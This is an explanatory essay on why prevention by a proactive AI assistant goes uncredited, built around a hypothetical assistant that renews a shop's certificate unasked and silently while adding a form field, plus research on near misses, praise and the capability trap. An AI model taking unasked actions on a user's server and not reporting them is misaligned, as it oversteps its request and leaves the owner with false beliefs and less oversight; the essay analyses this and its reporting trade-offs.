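# Why problems an AI assistant prevents unasked go unnoticed, and whether it should report them

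## What it means to prevent a problem without being asked

A proactive assistant is an AI system that offers help or acts without waiting for a request. Some of its work is preventive, meaning that it deals with faults before they cause harm. When prevention works, the harm doesn't occur, so the person who benefited has little reason to think that anybody did anything useful. People in public health and disaster planning knew this long before there were AI assistants.

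Suppose a shop owner who sells through a website asks an assistant to add a field to the order form. While working on the site, the assistant notices that its security certificate expires on Saturday. The certificate is a file that lets a customer's browser confirm that it has reached the real shop rather than an impostor. Once it expires, browsers will show a warning page in place of the shop, effectively closing it. The assistant renews the certificate and adds the field. The site works normally on Saturday, and the owner never learns that there was a risk.

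Most websites renew their certificates automatically, so an approaching expiry date is not an emergency in itself. In this case, there is a 50% chance that automatic renewal was broken. If it was, there is a 90% chance that nobody else would have caught the fault in time. An outage costs the shop $4,000. A real assistant would seldom have such exact figures, but they let us calculate what the renewal was worth, whether or not anyone noticed it.

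Renewing the certificate was an unasked action, meaning one that the user neither requested nor clearly implied in their instructions. People who ask for a new field don't spell out every step, so testing the form afterwards is part of the request even though the owner never mentioned it. The certificate has nothing to do with the form, so the request didn't imply renewing it. The same renewal would have been part of the job if the owner had said "make sure the shop stays open this weekend".

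An averted problem is a harm that did not happen but would have, or probably would have, had nobody acted. To tell whether an assistant averted one, a person needs to know what would have happened without the assistant's action but with other people still doing their jobs. The hosting company, for example, might have spotted the trouble. The shop would have gone down only if automatic renewal was broken (a 50% chance) and everyone else missed it (90%), a combined chance of 45%. Across a hundred shops in this position, the renewal would be a sensible precaution for all of them but would avert a Saturday outage for only about 45. The other 55 would have been fine without any help. An owner who sees a working website on Saturday cannot tell which group the shop was in.

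Credit is the gratitude, trust, good rating or continued permission that an actor receives for a good result. For an assistant, permission may well matter most, since an owner who sees no use in its access to the server can take that access away. The management scholars Nelson Repenning and John Sterman wrote that nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened. The certificate example fits this pattern, because the assistant gets credit only for the form field.

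### Silent fix, reported fix, warning

When the assistant saw the expiry date, it renewed the certificate and said nothing. It could instead have renewed it and said so, or left it alone and warned the owner.

| | What the owner sees when the job is done | What the owner sees on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Silent fix | The new field, and perhaps a job that took longer or cost more than expected | A working shop |
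| Reported fix | The new field, and a note that the certificate was about to expire, that automatic renewal looked unreliable and that the assistant has renewed it | A working shop |
| Warning only | The new field, and a note that the certificate expires on Saturday and that automatic renewal may be broken | A working shop if the owner renews it; if not, roughly a 45% chance of a closed one |

When an assistant fixes a problem silently, the owner can notice only the downsides. The owner may wonder why a one-line change to a form took so long. If the owner later finds an unexplained change to the server's settings, it will look more like meddling than help.

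The note in a reported fix is an averted-problem report, a message that describes what the assistant did unasked and what harm this is thought to have prevented. The owner learns about the renewal from the note but has little basis for judging whether it was needed, because Saturday looks the same whether the renewal saved the shop or automatic renewal would have worked anyway. Unless the note includes evidence the owner can check, the owner has to trust the assistant's claim.

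A warning leaves the decision and the work to the owner, and it only helps if the owner reads it before Saturday. Its advantage over both kinds of fix is that the problem can still occur and show the owner that the warning was right. If the owner ignores the warning, this will happen about 45 times in 100. Otherwise, the owner will probably conclude that the assistant worries too much. An owner who heeds the warning spends a few minutes preventing the problem, with the same result on Saturday as a reported fix, and may also see at first hand whether the automatic renewal was broken.

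Renewing the certificate without asking is easy to justify, because renewal is cheap and rarely does damage. If the only available fix involved deleting files or spending a large sum of the owner's money, a warning would seem much better than acting, even if an outage were very likely.

### The prevention paradox and the preparedness paradox

Two ideas from other fields are relevant to the owner's quiet Saturday. People often confuse their similar names, but the ideas lead to different conclusions about whether the owner is making a mistake.

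The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox in 1981, in connection with heart disease. A measure can do a great deal of good across a population and still offer "little to each participating individual". Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, gives an example. Suppose each of 300 million people has a 2-in-10-million chance of catching and dying from some disease, and a preventive measure halves that chance. Each person's risk would fall by only 1 in 10 million, about the risk of death that an average American accepts on an average car trip, but the measure would prevent 30 deaths across the population.

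Put another way, ten million people have to take part for one of them to be saved. Epidemiologists call this the number needed to treat, and *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* uses it to explain Rose's point. The number depends on how well the measure works and how common the harm is, so when the harm is rare, many people go to some trouble for each one who benefits.

Real regulations can fit this pattern. Schwartz (2012), in *Child Safety, Absolute Risk, and the Prevention Paradox*, looked at the American ban on cribs with a side that slides down. Between 32 and 46 children died in accidents with such cribs from 2000 to 2010. Schwartz assumed that a tenth of the roughly 40 million children born in those years slept in one, which puts the risk at about 1 in 100,000. The assumption is rough, as Schwartz admits, but only the order of magnitude matters here. A parent who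 knew the figure, Schwartz argues, could reasonably decide that the convenience of the old crib was worth the risk. Rose's paradox therefore holds even when people are fully informed, because the benefit to each person really is tiny.

The preparedness paradox, by contrast, does involve a mistake. When good preparation keeps the damage small, people take that as a sign that the danger was never serious. The ozone layer is a standard example. In the 1980s scientists warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and that more skin cancer would follow. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals, which is one reason the disaster did not come. *The Prophet's Paradox*, a 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, describes the pattern as "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward",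 and tells of a critic who cited the ozone warnings as an example of exaggeration.

The preparedness paradox can explain why people overlook a real success, but it cannot show that there was one, because a false alarm also ends with nothing happening. People still argue about the year 2000 date fault in computers for this reason. In the ozone case, people can point to the cut in the chemicals as the reason the harm didn't happen, but the shop owner sees only a normal Saturday and has no such cause to point to.

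During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people used "prevention paradox" for the preparedness paradox, meaning that the public doubted the restrictions because the predicted wave had not arrived. Others use similar words for the invisibility of success. *The paradox of prevention* says the paradox is that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens", and imagines the makers of a hospital television series trying to build an episode around whether Betty's blood pressure is still down. The confusion is understandable because nobody can point to the 30 people in Kelleher's example who would have died, or to the skin cancers that never developed, and in both cases few people feel that they owe anyone thanks.

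The preparedness paradox is the one that applies to the assistant's renewal of the certificate, because the benefit is sizable and goes entirely to one owner, who had a 45% chance of losing $4,000. In Rose's terms, an assistant would have to renew between two and three certificates like this one to prevent one outage, compared with ten million people for each life saved in Kelleher's example. The owner doesn't know these facts, but if they did, they would almost certainly want the renewal and, unlike the parent with the crib, would have no reasonable ground for dismissing it.

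Still, the comparison with the ozone warnings doesn't fit a silent fix exactly. The critic had heard the warnings and drew the wrong conclusion when the harm didn't appear. The website's owner never heard of the danger, so they have drawn no conclusion about it. If the assistant reports the fix or gives a warning, the owner is in the critic's position, because they know about the danger and can weigh it against the fact that nothing went wrong on Saturday.

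Rose's paradox can still apply to an assistant that takes very small precautions for very many people. If an assistant saved a backup before every edit, and one backup in 100,000 turned out to matter, a company with millions of users would have a real reduction in lost work. Each user would face a slight delay, and would be right to say that a particular backup was worth almost nothing. Telling the user about that backup would correct no error, so a case for making backups would have to rest on their total benefit or on how short the delay is.

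### What proactive assistants do in 2026

Computing researchers recognize unasked help as a subject but disagree on where it begins. *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026) defines the field as systems that infer a user's situation, anticipate needs or risks, and then deliver information or act without an explicit request. Lee contrasts this with reactive, context-aware and predictive computing. In the certificate example, a reactive system adds the form field and stops. A context-aware system adapts to the present situation, for instance by holding back the change while customers are placing orders. A predictive system works out that the certificate may lapse on Saturday. On Lee's account, none of these systems is proactive, because a proactive system must also decide whether to do anything about the possible lapse, and what to do.

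Lee's examples include both warnings and actions. A wearable device warns its user before a health risk increases, while a smart home adjusts itself to the comfort it predicts its occupants will want. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a June 2026 workshop on human-computer interaction, adds navigation systems that suggest a route before congestion occurs and office software that anticipates scheduling conflicts. It also cites GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and Google Gemini as signs that proactive agents are taking a larger part in professional and personal life. These general examples aren't evidence of how well any product prevents problems, but several have the same structure as the certificate example. A driver who takes the suggested route avoids the traffic jam and usually never finds out how long the delay would have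 been.

Zargham and colleagues complain that people often call a system proactive when it only sends reminders or recommends content. In the terms of the shop example, a reminder is at most a warning. Organizational psychologists define proactive behaviour more strictly, as behaviour that is self-initiated, looks to the future and aims to improve a situation or prevent a problem. An assistant that renews a certificate unasked would meet that definition.

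Developers have few suitable tools for judging whether such an assistant is any good. Researchers are studying how people respond to unrequested help, but Zargham and colleagues point out that the questionnaires in common use, such as the System Usability Scale, have been validated only for systems that wait for instructions. They add that current evaluations often overlook the user's sense of control and consent when a system acts unasked. A satisfaction score also can't easily reflect a problem that was averted. If the shop owner filled in such a form on Sunday, the ratings would be for the new field and the time it took to add it.

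## Why a problem that never happened is hard to notice

The shop owner who rates the assistant on Sunday leaves out the certificate because nothing about Saturday brought it to mind. If the owner thinks carefully about Saturday without knowing what the assistant did, the owner will end up further from the truth.

### What a quiet Saturday does to the owner's beliefs

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. The idea behind it is that evidence supports whichever explanation made that evidence more likely. A shop with working automatic renewal is sure to have a quiet Saturday, while a shop with broken renewal will probably close, so a quiet Saturday is a reason to think that the renewal works. The rule gives the size of the change:

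P(broken | quiet) = P(broken) × P(quiet | broken) ÷ P(quiet)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". P(quiet) is the overall chance of a quiet Saturday across shops with and without broken renewal.

Suppose this owner knows more than the one in the original example. The owner knows when the certificate expires, that there is a 50% chance automatic renewal is broken, and that there is a 10% chance somebody else would catch the fault in time. The owner does not know that the assistant renews certificates. The owner therefore expects a quiet Saturday with probability 0.5 × 0.1 (renewal is broken but somebody else catches it) plus 0.5 × 1 (renewal works), or 0.55. Saturday is quiet, so the owner's estimate of the chance that renewal is broken falls from 50% to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%.

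Counting shops gives the same result. Of 200 shops like this one, the owner would expect 100 to have broken renewal. Ninety of those would close on Saturday, and ten would stay open because somebody else stepped in. All 100 shops with working renewal would also stay open. That makes 110 open shops, ten of which have broken renewal.

A few months later the new certificate is due to expire, and the assistant again renews it by hand without repairing the automatic system. The owner now expects only one of the ten faulty shops to get through a second expiry, along with the 100 sound ones. About 1% of the shops that get through (1 in 101) would therefore be faulty.

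The owner's arithmetic is correct, but one of the inputs is wrong. The owner gave a shop with broken renewal a 10% chance of a quiet Saturday, when the chance was 100% because the assistant was renewing certificates. Looking at the certificate wouldn't reveal the mistake, since an automatic renewal and one by the assistant both leave a new expiry date. The error could be expensive if the owner now takes away the assistant's access to the server. The chance of an outage at the next expiry would then be 45%, but the owner would put it at less than 1%.

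If the owner knows the assistant renewed the certificate, Saturday would be quiet whether the automatic system was broken or working. The owner's belief in a fault therefore stays at 50%, and would stay there even after ten such Saturdays. If the owner only suspects an unseen renewal and thinks it is 50% likely, the chance of a quiet Saturday with a broken system rises from 10% to 55%, and the belief in a fault falls only to about 35%.

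A server log can make the owner more confident that the automatic renewal system is broken. Suppose the assistant shows the owner a log of the system trying and failing several times to renew the certificate. A broken system would nearly always leave such a log, while a working one might do so once in 200 cases, for example because of a temporary network fault. An owner who was 50% sure that the system was broken should now be more than 99% sure.

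| What the owner knows | Belief that renewal is broken after one quiet expiry | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the assistant's renewals | 9% | 1% |
| That the assistant renewed the certificate each time | 50% | 50% |
| That the assistant renewed it, and that the log shows failed attempts | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A silent fix therefore leaves the owner worse informed than they were on Friday. A bare notice prevents that error, but the owner needs evidence about the fault itself to tell whether the renewal was needed. Even with the log, the chance that the assistant averted an outage is about 90%, because the hosting company might still have stepped in.

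The calculation assumes that the assistant renews every certificate close to expiry. If it acted only when it had found signs of trouble, the bare notice would be some evidence of a fault, and an owner who knew this should raise their estimate above 50%. How far above would depend on how often the assistant's suspicions are right, which the owner can't learn from quiet Saturdays either.

### Fifty renewals and one visible mistake

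Prevented problems are just as hard to notice when someone reviews many cases together. Suppose the assistant's developer reviews 50 such certificate renewals at 50 shops. In one, the assistant mistakenly left the address of the payment page out of the new certificate, so browsers blocked the checkout for a morning and the shop lost $500 in orders. The other 49 went smoothly.

The developer's records will show 50 certificate renewals, one complaint and one loss of $500. In the example, the renewals also prevented 22 or 23 outages on average, but the records don't include these, because customers who reach the shop as usual don't complain. From the records alone, the developer would calculate that each renewal cost $10 on average and achieved nothing, and might sensibly switch the feature off, even though the prevented outages would have cost $4,000 each, far more than the one mistake.

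The owners would still underestimate the number of faults if they pooled what they know. Automatic renewal is broken at about 25 of the 50 shops. But if each owner with a quiet Saturday reasoned as the careful owner did above, each would estimate a 9% chance of a fault, and together they would expect only four or five broken systems.

More data of the same kind would make the records look worse. After 5,000 renewals with the same rate of mistakes, they would show 100 failures costing $50,000 and still no averted outages. The developer lacks a comparison with shops where nobody renewed the certificate.

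A less thorough assistant would leave better evidence that it was useful. If it overlooked the expiry date at five of the 50 shops, about two of those five would close on Saturday, and those two outages would be the best sign in the records that the other 45 renewals mattered. If the assistant catches every expiry date, there are no outages from which anyone could learn how dangerous the dates were.

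### Learning from something absent

All of this would hold for a perfect reasoner, but people also learn more slowly from things that are missing than from things that are present. Jenkins and Sainsbury first observed this, now called the feature-positive effect, in pigeons in 1969. The pigeons learned faster when the presence of a mark signaled food than when its absence did.

In *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, Rassin describes the experiment that firmly established the effect in people, which Newman, Wolff and Hearst published in 1980. Participants saw cards with four symbols each, such as a triangle, a square or a star. They guessed whether each card was "good", then learned whether they were right. A card was good for some participants if it had a triangle, and for others if it didn't. The first group needed 17.8 cards on average to discover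 the rule, and the second needed 62.9.

Other researchers have replicated the effect. In 1982, Richardson and Massel gave the same people both kinds of rule, and the participants needed 39 trials when the clue was a letter's presence and 59 when it was a letter's absence. The difference appeared only when the two rules used different letters. It disappeared when people first learned that a letter's presence mattered and then had to learn that the same letter's absence did, presumably because they already knew what to look for. *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature in Feature-Positive and Feature-Negative* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986) reports a similar result with matching letters in place of a single symbol. Adults again solved the task in fewer trials when the match was present on the good cards.

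The effect seems real, but its size varies a good deal. Rassin gave 82 students ten puzzles. Each was a page with ten groups of symbols, some with a picture of a cat in the middle, and the students had to work out what predicted the cat. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five puzzles in which the clue was a symbol's presence and 2.52 of the five in which it was a symbol's absence. About 40% of the students showed the effect, another 40% did equally well on both kinds, and 20% did better with absences. Rassin's statistical test gave only weak evidence of a difference.

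The gap may be smaller partly because Rassin's students could see all ten groups at once. When you see one card at a time, you can notice a missing triangle only if you remember that earlier cards had one. Showing everything on one page mostly removes the need to remember. This is a guess, since no single theory explains the effect well. If it's right, the shop owner has the harder task, because expiry dates come months apart and nobody lays them out on one page.

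The owner's problem also differs from the card game. In the game, an absence predicted that a card was good, while the owner has to connect a renewal that happened with an outage that didn't. Researchers include this kind of link in the feature-positive effect, but the card experiment didn't test it directly. The participants also got feedback after every guess and saw plenty of cards of both kinds. An owner whose assistant never misses a renewal sees no outages, and so has no contrast to learn the rule from, however good the owner is at noticing absences.

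Discovering a rule is also a different task from weighing two explanations, as the owner does on Saturday. Cherubini (2013) reviews findings of the effect in learning and visual search, and quotes an earlier researcher's view that its extent in evaluating hypotheses "remains to be seen". The card experiments are therefore better evidence that owners will fail to spot a pattern of prevention than that they will misjudge a pattern they have already thought of.

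Rassin (2014), in *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, reduced the feature positive effect by telling participants that the solution to a problem might lie in something being absent. A user who has wondered why the shop never has certificate trouble is better able to find the answer than one who has never thought to ask.

### Rating the outcome

Research on near misses is closer to the case of an owner who knows about the danger. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or late action. In the experiments, luck prevented the harm, so they can't directly measure how much credit people give for prevention. They do show how people judge a decision when they know that things could have gone badly but didn't.

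Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version they read, the manager's decisions ended in a successful mission, a near miss in which luck prevented failure, or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings to the successful manager and the one with the near miss, and significantly different ratings to the manager who failed.

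If users rate assistants in this way, a careless assistant will do surprisingly well. An assistant that saw the expiry date and did nothing would get the same outcome-based rating as one that renewed the certificate at the 55 shops in 100 that stay open anyway. The careful assistant does better only at the other 45, where its users don't see the outage they would otherwise have had.

In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. In one experiment, they gave both groups the same data on failures and added a final paragraph about near misses for one group only. The near misses made the danger feel smaller, so participants could keep the right probability of failure in mind and still feel safer than it warranted. The careful owner, by contrast, calculated a wrong probability from a false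 assumption.

One explanation is that people attend to the case in front of them and neglect how often such cases go wrong. Kirshner (2021) takes this view in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, drawing on a theory that people neglect this more when they think in concrete detail. The concrete detail the shop owner has is that the website worked on Saturday.

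Field data from the 1970s also suggest that people who happened to escape flood damage became more willing to let their flood insurance lapse. The Newswise press release *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes later studies of floods and hurricanes in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

How people interpret a near miss affects how they judge later risks. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier (2015) quotes a summary of work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The researchers distinguish this from seeing it as a disaster that almost happened, which can make people feel more vulnerable and act more cautiously. An owner might draw opposite lessons from the same Saturday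 depending on whether it is described as "the certificate was about to expire and nothing happened" or "the shop was hours from closing".

*Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), an experiment with real money, did not find that near misses make people reckless. In it, 160 people bought and sold insurance against a roulette wheel with 18 fields. One field cost an uninsured player 18 units of the experiment's currency, each worth €0.80, so the fair price of insurance was one unit. A near-loss was a spin that stopped on a field next to the losing one. Near-losses had no significant effect on what participants privately said the insurance was worth to them, but when participants traded with each other in a market, buyers became more cautious after a near-loss and offered about a quarter of a unit more.

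Heinrich and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments relied on hypothetical scenarios, although the supplement to Dillon and Tinsley's paper does include a screen explaining payoffs to student participants. It may matter more that everyone at the roulette wheel could see that the chance of a loss was 1 in 18, so they had nothing to learn from a near-loss. An owner doesn't know whether automatic renewal is broken and has to judge the danger partly from experience. The roulette result is a good reason to doubt that near misses always breed overconfidence, but it is weak evidence about dangers whose odds are unknown. It also doesn't undermine the finding that raters treat a lucky manager like a successful one, because the roulette participants didn't rate anyone.

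People can learn to judge a near miss by more than its outcome. In three further studies, messages that stressed accountability, the importance of the project or the avoidance of risk led business students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically. Unlike the people in these studies, a shop owner with a working website seldom has a reason to ask what nearly went wrong.

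### Credit when the owner does know

Even if the owner has seen the log and accepts that the assistant probably prevented an outage, giving credit takes a small effort to imagine the Saturday outage that didn't happen. People make that effort less readily when things go well. *A Theory of Moral Praise*, a review by Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro of research on how people give praise, reports that bad events prompt more thought about causes, and more "what if" thinking, than good ones do. It also cites evidence that people give more praise when prompted to think about causes. If so, people would give some of the missing credit if they stopped to consider what the actor had done.

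People can also consider how much good somebody did, at least when they are shown the amounts. Tan, Anderson and Basu, in *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, ran four experiments with 1,617 participants in all. In one, participants compared pairs of people who had done the same kind of good deed in different amounts, such as donating 410 and 520 cans of food to a food bank. Asked how much more praise the person who did more deserved, on a scale from 1 ("equally praiseworthy") to 7 ("much more"), they gave an average of 3.33. A shop owner whose assistant prevents an outage on a Saturday can't see how that day would have gone otherwise, and has no count of the outages prevented.

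Familiarity may reduce credit further, because people seem to praise mainly good acts that they neither expect nor require. Psychologists asked 150 Americans to name one act they considered a duty and one that went beyond duty, and to rate from 1 to 7 how much praise someone would deserve for each. Duties averaged 3.8 and acts beyond duty 5.5. Participants also said they would be less likely to perform the acts beyond duty themselves.

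The link also works in reverse, since hearing an act praised makes people think it is unusual. The same psychologists had 580 people imagine tipping a taxi driver 15% in a foreign country and then overhearing a comment about it. People who overheard praise guessed that 26% of the locals tipped that much, while those who overheard a neutral remark guessed 51%. In a restaurant version with 300 people, the guesses were 27% and 60%.

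The owner may well see a favour the first time the assistant renews a certificate while adding a form field, but by the tenth time the owner has come to rely on it. The work is the same and the shop is in no less danger, but the renewal has moved from the kind of act that earns 5.5 towards the kind that earns 3.8. Routine prevention could therefore lose credit even if the owner read a full account of it every time.

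That step goes beyond the data, however, because the participants rated different acts and none of the studies followed one act as it became routine. The acts also differed in who benefited. When people named a beneficiary, the duties were mostly towards close family and the acts beyond duty mostly towards strangers, so part of the extra praise may have been for helping a stranger. Helping an old man with his bags or tipping a driver is also a matter of kindness, while renewing a certificate is closer to technical competence. The psychologists expected their findings to extend to praise for competence but did not test this.

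None of these experiments asked people to judge an AI system either. In the near-miss ratings and the studies of praise, people judged other people, and the card games and the roulette wheel didn't involve judging anyone. The difficulty of learning from absent events should still apply fairly well to AI systems, since it doesn't depend on who prevented the events. The owner's misleading calculation applies completely, because it depends only on what the owner knows.

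Praise is harder to predict. Anderson and colleagues argue that people use it mainly to build relationships with those who would make good partners, and that they look closely at a helper's motives before giving it. An owner may not think an assistant has motives, or may not want to build a relationship with it. But people can expect things of software as easily as of other people. The psychologists who studied duties gave the example of saving a life, which seems less exceptional from a doctor than from an engineer because it is part of a doctor's job. An owner who pays a monthly fee for an assistant may likewise come to see the renewals as part of what the fee covers, even though nobody asked for them.

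## Why organizations reward repair over prevention

A company's maintenance staff are in much the same position as an assistant on a monthly fee. The company pays them to keep the machines running, and on a day when every machine runs, few people could say what they did. But if a machine breaks and a mechanic works through the night to fix it, the whole morning shift knows who to thank.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is the best-known account of where this leads. The title is something an engineer at a car company told them. Repenning and Sterman asked why so few companies benefit from methods for improving their work, even when there is good evidence for the methods. Their main example is total quality management, which aims to find and remove the causes of defects. Companies that seriously committed to it did better than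 their competitors, yet fewer than 10% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, had a well-developed program.

Over about ten years, Repenning and Sterman did more than a dozen case studies in industries ranging from semiconductors to oil. They observed the work, interviewed the people doing it and reviewed records and performance figures. They also built simulation models of how improvement programs succeed or fail. The theory began with two programs at one carmaker, but they report seeing the same pattern in almost every organization they studied.

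### The capability trap

In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on how many hours people work and on their capability, which is how much they can produce in an hour. Capability is a stock, meaning it builds up and runs down over time. Maintenance, training and work on the causes of defects add to it, while wear and outdated procedures reduce it. The additions take a few months to have any effect for a fairly simple machine, and several years for something as complex as product development.

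When output falls short of its target, managers can get people to work harder or to work smarter. Working harder raises output at once, but only for as long as the extra effort lasts. Working smarter means spending time on capability, which makes every later hour more productive but doesn't reduce this week's shortfall, and some improvement projects fail. Repenning and Sterman draw each response as a balancing loop, because a shortfall leads to an action that reduces it.

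People can work only so many hours, so under enough pressure they start to skip maintenance, training and record-keeping. This shortcuts loop also closes the gap quickly. A pump that misses its service this week will probably still run next week, so for a while the company gets the extra production and saves the cost of the service.

The reinvestment loop strengthens whichever habit the company already has. Upkeep raises capability, which leaves more time for upkeep, and neglect does the reverse. Chemical plants fell into a cycle of neglect after the 1973 oil crisis, when companies cut maintenance budgets. A plant has to repair critical equipment when it breaks, so companies saved by cutting planned maintenance. Breakdowns increased, managers moved more mechanics to repairs, and operators who were behind on production became less willing to stop a working machine for service.

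Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. In *The Capability Trap*, Landry and Sterman give a reason companies fall into it more easily than they get out. Pressure to produce automatically cuts the time for improvement, but when improvement frees up time, somebody has to decide to use it for more improvement instead of cutting staff or raising targets.

Repenning and Sterman use a simple example to show why managers often don't notice what is happening. A company needs six more hours of productive work per person per week, and its managers, who think people are slacking, put on pressure. People gain two hours by cutting their breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by skipping improvement work and training. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth but can't see where the hours came from, so they think the pressure produced six hours of real extra effort, three times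 the actual amount.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a worker's 40-hour week consists of 32 hours of production, four of upkeep and four of breaks, and the worker makes ten units an hour. Under pressure, the worker gives up two hours of breaks and all the upkeep. Without upkeep, capability falls by 3% a month.

| | Hours of production per week | Units per hour | Units per week |
|---|---|---|---|
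| Before the pressure | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| First week of pressure | 38 | 10 | 380 |
| After three months | 38 | 9.1 | 347 |
| After six months | 38 | 8.3 | 317 |

After six months, the worker works six more productive hours a week than before but produces slightly less. By then the managers have had months of evidence that pressure works. They are more likely to conclude that people have started slacking again than to blame a decision from half a year ago, so they increase the pressure.

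Workers often make the mistake harder to spot. In every organization that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers routinely kept quiet about serious design problems because they feared their managers' reaction. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid known defects, hoping somebody else's would be discovered first.

### How rescuers rise

A company that depends on emergency repairs needs people who are good at them, and it promotes those people. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that the company's culture "rewards the heroes" and that the leader's own career had advanced this way. Over time, former rescuers fill more of the senior jobs, and they tend to favour people like themselves. Someone whose projects never get into trouble has fewer chances to impress them.

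A rescue may also attract the extra praise that people give to acts beyond duty, which Anderson et al. measured in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected Nor Required* (2024). A mechanic has a duty to service a pump on schedule, but probably not to give up a night's sleep to repair one. If the pump failed because somebody skipped the service, the company may praise the repair and never ask about the service.

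Sensible managers who have nothing against prevention can still favor repair, because they reward what they can see. A rescue comes with a crisis, a deadline and a visible result. The prevented breakdown does not appear in the company's records, just as the prevented outages did not appear in the records of the 50 certificate renewals.

### Du Pont and Lima

Two companies in the article escaped the trap. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont compared its maintenance with that of the best companies in its industry. It was spending 10–30% more per dollar of plant value, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time.

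A team led by Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a role-playing exercise called the Manufacturing Game. Players who skimped on planned maintenance kept their costs low for a while, then watched their plant deteriorate. Those who invested in it saw costs rise and running time fall before both improved. Players saw in a few hours what takes months or years in a real plant. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992.

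Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that hadn't. If the two groups started at the same level, the plants in the program ended up spending about a quarter less. Their pumps' reliability also improved faster, with the average time between failures growing by 12% each time a plant doubled its total operating experience, compared with 5% elsewhere. After three doublings, the gain would be about 40%, compared with 16%.

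One member of Du Pont's team predicted that the company would take people off the work as soon as problems decreased, and that the problems would then return. Despite the team's success, company-wide cost cutting did lead to large staff reductions, which limited the program's growth, and Ledet took early retirement.

Ledet then worked with British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, which adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen the same thing happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and the number of failures fell accordingly, from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The refinery estimated that the effort created $43 million of value a year and cost $320,000.

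In one of the smaller projects, a team stopped the refinery from burning off butane as waste, which saved $1.5 million a year. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000. People on the team had known about the waste and a way to stop it for eight years.

Repenning and Sterman write that Lima's improvements "did not go unnoticed". In 1998 Clark USA bought the refinery for $215 million and kept it open. This is the article's best evidence that prevention can earn credit when somebody measures it. But BP had announced in January 1996, well after the program began, that it would sell the refinery, and later that year it decided to close it. Much of the improvement may have come after that. If the sale was credit for the improvements, it came from the buyer and not from BP. The article also doesn't describe how Clark reached its decision, and Clark may have had other reasons for buying the refinery.

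### How well the argument holds up

The cases are suggestive but were not controlled tests. Repenning and Sterman don't report that Du Pont chose plants for the program at random, so the plants that joined may have had more motivated managers who would have cut costs anyway. Lima had no comparison refinery, and the threat of closure gave its staff a strong reason to improve anyway. Nobody measured who got credit at either company, and the claim about promotion rests on interviews, without a count of who was promoted and who wasn't.

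A plant can fall into the trap simply because the benefits of maintenance arrive late, even if its managers would gladly thank the mechanics, so the trap doesn't depend on the lack of credit described in the title. Later research supports the claim about delay better than the claim about credit.

Some of that research consists of further case studies. In *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, Lyneis and Sterman (2016) studied a large research university that had failed to make energy-saving investments that would have paid for themselves. Using fieldwork, statistical analysis and a simulation, they concluded that the university had fallen into the trap. This is surprising because a university with a large endowment and a long time horizon should find it easier than most organizations to wait for a return.

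Landry and Sterman apply the idea to public services, including the Washington Metro. Federal inspectors found in 2015 that its staff had missed or fallen behind on preventive maintenance, partly because of staffing limits. A former general manager recalled that two-thirds of the people due at a safety training session wouldn't turn up, because their managers thought they were needed for something more important. This fits the shortcuts loop well, but Landry and Sterman say they are not offering definitive evidence and warn that other vicious circles can look similar. For example, an electricity company can lose customers, raise its prices and then lose more customers without having neglected maintenance.

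Experiments give firmer evidence that delay misleads people. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2023) had people run a simulated service company. When results took longer to appear, both ordinary participants and experienced managers drifted towards strategies that brought quick gains.

*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, an early version of the work, describes one experiment in which 249 participants set pay and the way work was organized over 24 simulated quarters, and did this four times. Investing in skilled staff was 50% more profitable than keeping labour cheap, but the costs came first. Participants randomly assigned to longer delays ended up closer to the cheap-labour strategy and earned lower profits. They had a financial incentive to find the best long-term strategy and no boss to impress,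 so late feedback alone was enough to put them off investing in staff. The effect was modest, though. Delay, random noise in the results and the participants' backgrounds together explained at most 7% of the variation in any outcome.

People don't always do too little maintenance. In *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, Tan and Basten (2026) gave 180 students an imaginary machine that became more likely to fail at every stage. At each stage, the students saw the current chance of failure and decided whether to pay for prevention, which ended the round, or keep the machine running.

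The best moment to act depends on what one more stage of waiting is worth. If the machine survives, waiting earns another stage's benefit, *b*. If it fails, the owner suffers the loss *A* but is spared the cost of prevention, *a*. With a chance of failure *p*, the two sides balance when (1 − *p*) × *b* = *p* × (*A* − *a*), which gives

*p* = *b* ÷ (*A* + *b* − *a*)

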